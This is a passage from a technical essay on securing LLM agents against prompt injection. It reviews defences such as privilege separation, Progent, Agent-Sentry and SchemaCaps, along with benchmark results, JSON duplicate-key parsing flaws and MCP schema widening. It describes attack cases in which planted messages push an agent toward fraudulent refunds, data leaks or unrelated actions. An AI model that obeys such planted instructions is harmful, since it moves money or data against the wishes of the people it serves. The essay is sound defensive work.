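That check is useful in the assistant that customers use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture shop's chatbot that a customer might trick into returning somebody else's order. The proposed remedy is to require the customer's credentials for such an action, or to block the model's access to other customers' data for the whole session. Dana could still persuade the model to refund an undamaged item from her own order.

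### What an enum can carry and a note can't

An attacker can express much more through some arguments than through others. The figures below are the numbers of values that the strict schema accepts for each argument, assuming the note contains only printable English characters.

| Argument | Possible values |
|---|---|
| `reason` | 4 |
| `amount_cents` | 49,901 |
| `order_id` | 1,000,000 |
| `note`, up to 500 characters | a number with 989 digits |

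What a field can contain matters more than how many values it allows. None of the million possible order numbers is an instruction, but a note can hold several paragraphs of instructions. Suppose a second model reads the week's refunds every Friday and can issue store credit. If the first model has copied an attacker's text into `note`, the injection reaches the second model too. The `reason` field can pass on only one of four words that the shop chose.

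*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on this difference. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a separate privileged model chooses every action without seeing that text. The quarantined model can send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, and a provider's structured output feature enforces those types. The defence also keeps lists of these values short, because a long series could spell out a message.

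In the shop, the quarantined model could read Dana's email and return this:

```json
{ "order_index": 2, "damage_reported": true, "reason": "damaged" }
```

`order_index` is a position in the list of Dana's own orders, which the harness already has. An instruction in the email may take over the quarantined model completely, but that model still can't pass the instruction on.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three agents:

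- **Shopping.** The agent had to buy a product that matched one of 500 requests. An attacker's review tried to drive it away from the right product. In the defended version, the quarantined model turned each review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the privileged model received the medians.
- **Scheduling.** The agent arranged meetings by email for 100 simulated pairs of people, and a malicious recipient tried to obtain the user's private calendar entries. The privileged model received only a list of time slots.
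- **Bug fixing.** The agent repaired real software from 180 bug reports, and text in the report told it to create an unrelated file. The privileged model received the type of bug, some file and line numbers, and a repair plan that another model had written without reading the report.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
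|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so they should hold for attacks that Jacob and colleagues didn't try, as long as those attacks depend on getting an instruction through. The loss in performance depends on the task. A meeting time fits into a list of slots without losing information, but a bug report explains in words what went wrong, and the agent made a third fewer successful repairs without those words. Finding the right types for the bug-fixing agent also took a lot of trial and error.

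With this method, an attacker can still make the quarantined model return false data, such as `"damage_reported": true` for an undamaged mug. Jacob and colleagues don't count such deception as prompt injection, but it costs a shop just as much. Dana could get the same result by simply saying that the mug was cracked.

### Six ways to arrange an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. For refunds, the designs might work as follows.

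| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a few fixed actions and never receives the results | Influence the pick, if the text is in the customer's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any messages | Change the arguments, such as the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each damage report and returns true or false, and code does the rest | Get its own report marked true |
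| Dual LLM | A model without tools finds the order number, and the model with tools passes it on unread | Supply the wrong number |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task in advance, and the program handles the messages | Change values that pass through the program |
| Context minimization | The harness deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a lookup | Influence the lookup |

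Planning in advance isn't enough to protect a tool that moves money. If the plan already contains a refund, an attacker can do damage by changing the order number or the amount, without adding a tool call. Several of the other patterns need narrow types to work. In one of the ten case studies, a medical chatbot summarizes a patient's symptoms before another step uses the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that a structured summary with no free text leaves no room for an injection.

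"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" assesses its case studies by reasoning and measures no attack rates. It also describes reliable guarantees as unlikely for general-purpose agents built on the current class of models, which is why all six of its patterns restrict what the agent can do. Such restrictions suit a refund assistant because it doesn't need to browse the web or write code.

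### Progent: a narrower schema for each task

The schema of `issue_refund` has to accept every refund the shop might ever make. For Dana's mug, the assistant needs only one of them. Progent, a system for controlling an agent's tool calls, adds rules that apply to a single task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write the conditions on arguments in JSON Schema, so a rule for this refund could look much like the tool's own schema (in simplified form):

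```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "effect": "allow",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": { "const": "ORD-104233" },
    "amount_cents": { "maximum": 2500 }
  }
}
```

The planted refund of $480 on `ORD-104871` passes the tool's schema but fails this rule on two counts. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the policy is an allow-list too. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message by default and can carry on with the real task.

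Writing such rules by hand for every customer would be impractical, so a language model writes them:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the policy model turns the user's request into a first set of rules.
2. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules.
3. When a tool result brings new information, the policy model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones block.
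5. If they wouldn't, Progent adopts them automatically. If they would, it asks for approval.

If the order lookup shows the mug cost $18, Progent can lower the maximum to 1800 without asking anyone. If a planted message causes the policy model to add another order, the solver detects the expansion whatever the message says. The developer decides whether a person, a fixed rule for each tool, or nobody approves expansions.

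Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data their tools return. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its real tasks. In this test, they approved every expansion of the rules automatically to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules, without any updates, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few to check.

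On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. A model that writes rules from names and descriptions has little chance of telling such tools apart.

The solver guarantees only that permissions don't grow without approval. If the first rules are too broad, everything they allow stays allowed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection and adds that an update based on a malicious tool result may loosen the rules. That is a real danger if updates are approved automatically, while with human review the risk depends on the reviewer. Progent also doesn't prevent harm from calls the rules allow. Suppose Dana only asks where her parcel is, but the policy model thinks a refund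 might be necessary and allows $25 for her mug. A planted message can then still trigger that refund.

### Agent-Sentry: where did the value come from?

Agent-Sentry tracks the origin of each argument. For every value, the model has to report which message or tool result the value came from and whether the model copied it, derived it or made it up. The harness removes these extra fields before the tool runs. If `ORD-104233` comes from the employee's request and `ORD-104871` comes from an outsider's message, the extra fields distinguish the two refunds, although both fit the schema.

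Each action then goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of tool calls and the sources of the arguments with recordings of earlier runs, some legitimate and some under attack. It allows the action, blocks it or leaves it undecided.
2. For undecided actions, ordinary code checks sensitive values such as recipients and account numbers. It allows the action if it knows the values from legitimate runs or can confirm that they came from a trusted source.
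3. A language model judges what remains by comparing the action with the user's request and a short extract of the untrusted text.

Sequeira and colleagues built two classifiers, one trained by machine learning and one that combines hand-written tests. They recorded 5,380 runs of seven agents, including 2,081 with a successful attack, and replayed the recordings through the defence. They also used recordings from the original tasks of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. For comparison, they ran Progent and CaMeL, a system that writes a program in advance.

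| Defence | New recordings: legitimate runs allowed | New recordings: attacks blocked | Original tasks: legitimate runs allowed | Original tasks: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, hand-written tests | 89.3% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | not tested | not tested | 31.0% | 99.3% |

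On the new recordings, the trained classifier settled 96% of actions by itself, and only 3% reached the language model. It did much worse on the original tasks, where it stopped almost a third of legitimate runs. The recordings of those tasks include only 126 legitimate runs, which is very little training data. The users in them also tend to leave everything to an untrusted file, as in "read this file and pay the bill," so the account number comes from outside the user's request even in a legitimate run.

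Sequeira and colleagues report a headline result of 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed, but this comes from a version with hand-written tests that they fitted to the same recordings they tested it on. The figures in the table come from recordings the system hadn't used, so they better indicate how it would work in a shop.

The comparison is also limited as evidence against Progent, because Sequeira and colleagues gave it one fixed policy per agent. Such a policy must either include Lily's address and let the attack through, or exclude it and break the tasks that need it. Shi and colleagues' version writes new rules for every task, so it could exclude her address when the user only wants to delete a calendar event. The poor result on the new recordings is strong evidence against a fixed list of permitted values, but weaker evidence against rules written for one request.

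Agent-Sentry also has weaknesses. It relies on the model to report the sources, and an attacker may have misled that model. The harness checks some reports, for example by searching earlier tool results for the value, but it can't verify all of them. A forged invoice that looks exactly like a real one may also pass, because its account number is where an account number should be. And the classifier relies on at least one argument coming from untrusted text. That condition isn't met if a planted message tells the assistant to fully refund the order under discussion, because the order number comes from the customer and the amount from the shop's records.

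The shop can get part of the benefit with a few lines of code. The harness can check whether the order number in the call appears exactly in the employee's request and, if it doesn't, ask the employee to confirm it. This stops the refund on `ORD-104871`, although an employee who pastes an outsider's whole message into the request would defeat the check.

### Check and run the same object

Any of these checks can fail if the checker and the tool read the same text differently. JSON makes this possible because it doesn't define what a repeated key means. The internet standard *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017) says that keys in an object should be unique but doesn't forbid repeats, and it calls the behavior of software that receives them "unpredictable." Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return every pair.

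Suppose a call contains `amount_cents` twice, first as 2500 and then as 48000. A policy checker that keeps the first value approves a $25 refund. It forwards the original text to the refund server, which keeps the last value and pays $480. A closed schema doesn't prevent this, since `amount_cents` is a declared key. JSON Schema validators usually receive data that a parser has already reduced to one value per key, so they can't detect the repeat.

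In 2017, the database CouchDB had a flaw of this kind that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) explains that the database's two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and one in JavaScript, treated a repeated `roles` key differently. According to Rapid7, CouchDB used the second `roles` entry to decide whether to accept a new user's record and the first to decide what that user could do afterwards.

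NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* describes a similar fault in the MCP toolkit for Go, which ignored capitalization when it matched the keys of protocol messages. Version 1.3.1 switched to another parser, which ignored certain invisible characters at the end of a key. Docker's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* explains that a filter between client and server that looked for exact key names could miss a message that the toolkit would act on. These keys belong to the message around the tool call, so the tool's own schema doesn't cover them.

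The harness can avoid the problem by parsing the text once, rejecting repeats, and giving the tool the same object that it checked:

```python
def no_repeats(pairs):
    result = {}
    for key, value in pairs:
        if key in result:
            raise ValueError(f"Repeated key: {key}")
        result[key] = value
    return result

call = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_repeats)
validate(call, schema)
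problem = check_refund(call, customer)
if problem is None:
    issue_refund(call)
```

If the tool runs on another company's server, the harness should write new JSON from the checked object instead of forwarding the model's text. The server then parses JSON without repeated keys, and a closed schema has already rejected unusual spellings of the declared ones. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015), the JSON profile that recommends the "must ignore" rule, forbids duplicate names, including those that become identical once their escaped characters are decoded.

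### An update can grant new powers

Tool servers release new versions, and a new schema can accept calls that nobody considered when they approved the tool. For example, Desktop Commander is an MCP server that can run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the closed schema for its `execute_command` tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, which could be any string.

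Every old call still worked, so the change met the usual standard. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) argue in *SchemaCaps* that this standard doesn't check whether a user's existing permissions still have the same effect. A user might have allowed only certain commands, assuming that a particular shell would interpret them. Once the model can choose the shell, the same command may do something else.

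The two questions run in opposite directions. S is the set of calls the old schema accepts, and S′ is the set the new one accepts.

- The update is backward compatible if S is contained in S′, so every old call still passes.
- The update adds no authority, roughly, if S′ is contained in S, so no new call passes.

For `issue_refund`, the two tests can give any combination of answers:

| Update | Do all old calls still pass? | Does the schema accept anything new? |
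|---|---|---|
| Reword the description | yes | no |
| Add an optional `payout_account` | yes | yes |
| Lower the largest refund to $200 | no | no |
| Add a required `payout_account` | no | yes |

"Roughly" is necessary because a missing argument also has an effect. If an update removes `order_id`, the schema accepts no new values for it, but the server now decides which order to refund. SchemaCaps therefore compares the values that each argument can take, and counts a missing argument as its declared default or, if it has none, as "server decides." If no argument gains a value, the user's approval stands. Otherwise SchemaCaps suspends the tool and asks the user. By default it assumes every argument might matter, so a server can't hide a dangerous argument behind a harmless name.

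The rule is informative only if schemas are closed. If the old version of `execute_command` had been open, it would already have accepted a `shell` key with any value, so the user would have approved `shell` without seeing it named. Declaring the key later would add nothing to what the schema accepts.

### 604 releases of 39 servers

To find out how often this happens, Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas between consecutive sampled releases. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened some part of the schema.

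Most widenings are probably harmless, such as letting the model ask for 200 search results instead of 100. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a selection of arguments by hand to identify those that carry authority, and a third settled their disagreements. An argument carried authority if its value could change what a tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. At least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened such an argument. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, and one mobile-automation server added two file-path arguments to 37 tools at once.

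Ameur and colleagues also counted how often different rules would have asked the user to approve an existing tool again.

| Rule | Questions | What it accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | nothing |
| Ask when the input schema changes | 1,197 | new descriptions |
| Ask when old calls stop working | 617 | all 412 compatible widenings |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | new descriptions, and schemas that only became narrower |

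SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule prompt users nearly the same number of times, but about different updates. The compatibility rule prompts them about updates that break old calls, including 333 that only narrowed a schema and gave the server nothing new, but it doesn't prompt them about `shell`. Pinning, which prompts users about every schema change, is safer than either and much simpler to build, but it produces almost twice as many prompts as SchemaCaps. Users who get too many prompts tend to approve without reading, and Ameur and colleagues worry that even 645 could have that effect. They haven't tested the rule on real users.

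Common software doesn't seem to apply any of these rules by default. Ameur and colleagues looked at eight MCP clients, toolkits and scanners in September 2026. None of the six whose behavior they could determine asked for approval again when a schema widened. VS Code ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies if the arguments change. The Vercel AI SDK can report that a tool has changed, but only if the developer turns the feature on. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, didn't cover this.

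The rule has gaps even within its intended scope. Comparing two JSON Schemas is impossible in general, so SchemaCaps relies on a checker that sometimes can't reach an answer, which triggers a question. Any change to a schema whose keywords make one argument depend on another also triggers one. The full `issue_refund` schema uses `anyOf` for returns, so every edit to it would lead to a question, even one that only lowered the maximum refund. In a test with artificial schemas, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 changes that added authority. The researchers fixed both causes, and the new version accepted none. The servers in the study were popular packages rather than a random sample, so the figures don't show how common widening is across MCP.

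The most serious gap is that a server can change what its code does with the arguments while leaving its schema unchanged. Ameur and colleagues tested such an update along with several attacks that used a widened schema. SchemaCaps blocked every attack that depended on the widening, but the hidden code change succeeded under every rule they tried, including pinning. If a new release of the refund server paid the same $25 into a different account, the shop's harness would send the same valid call as before, and only the payment records would show where the money went.
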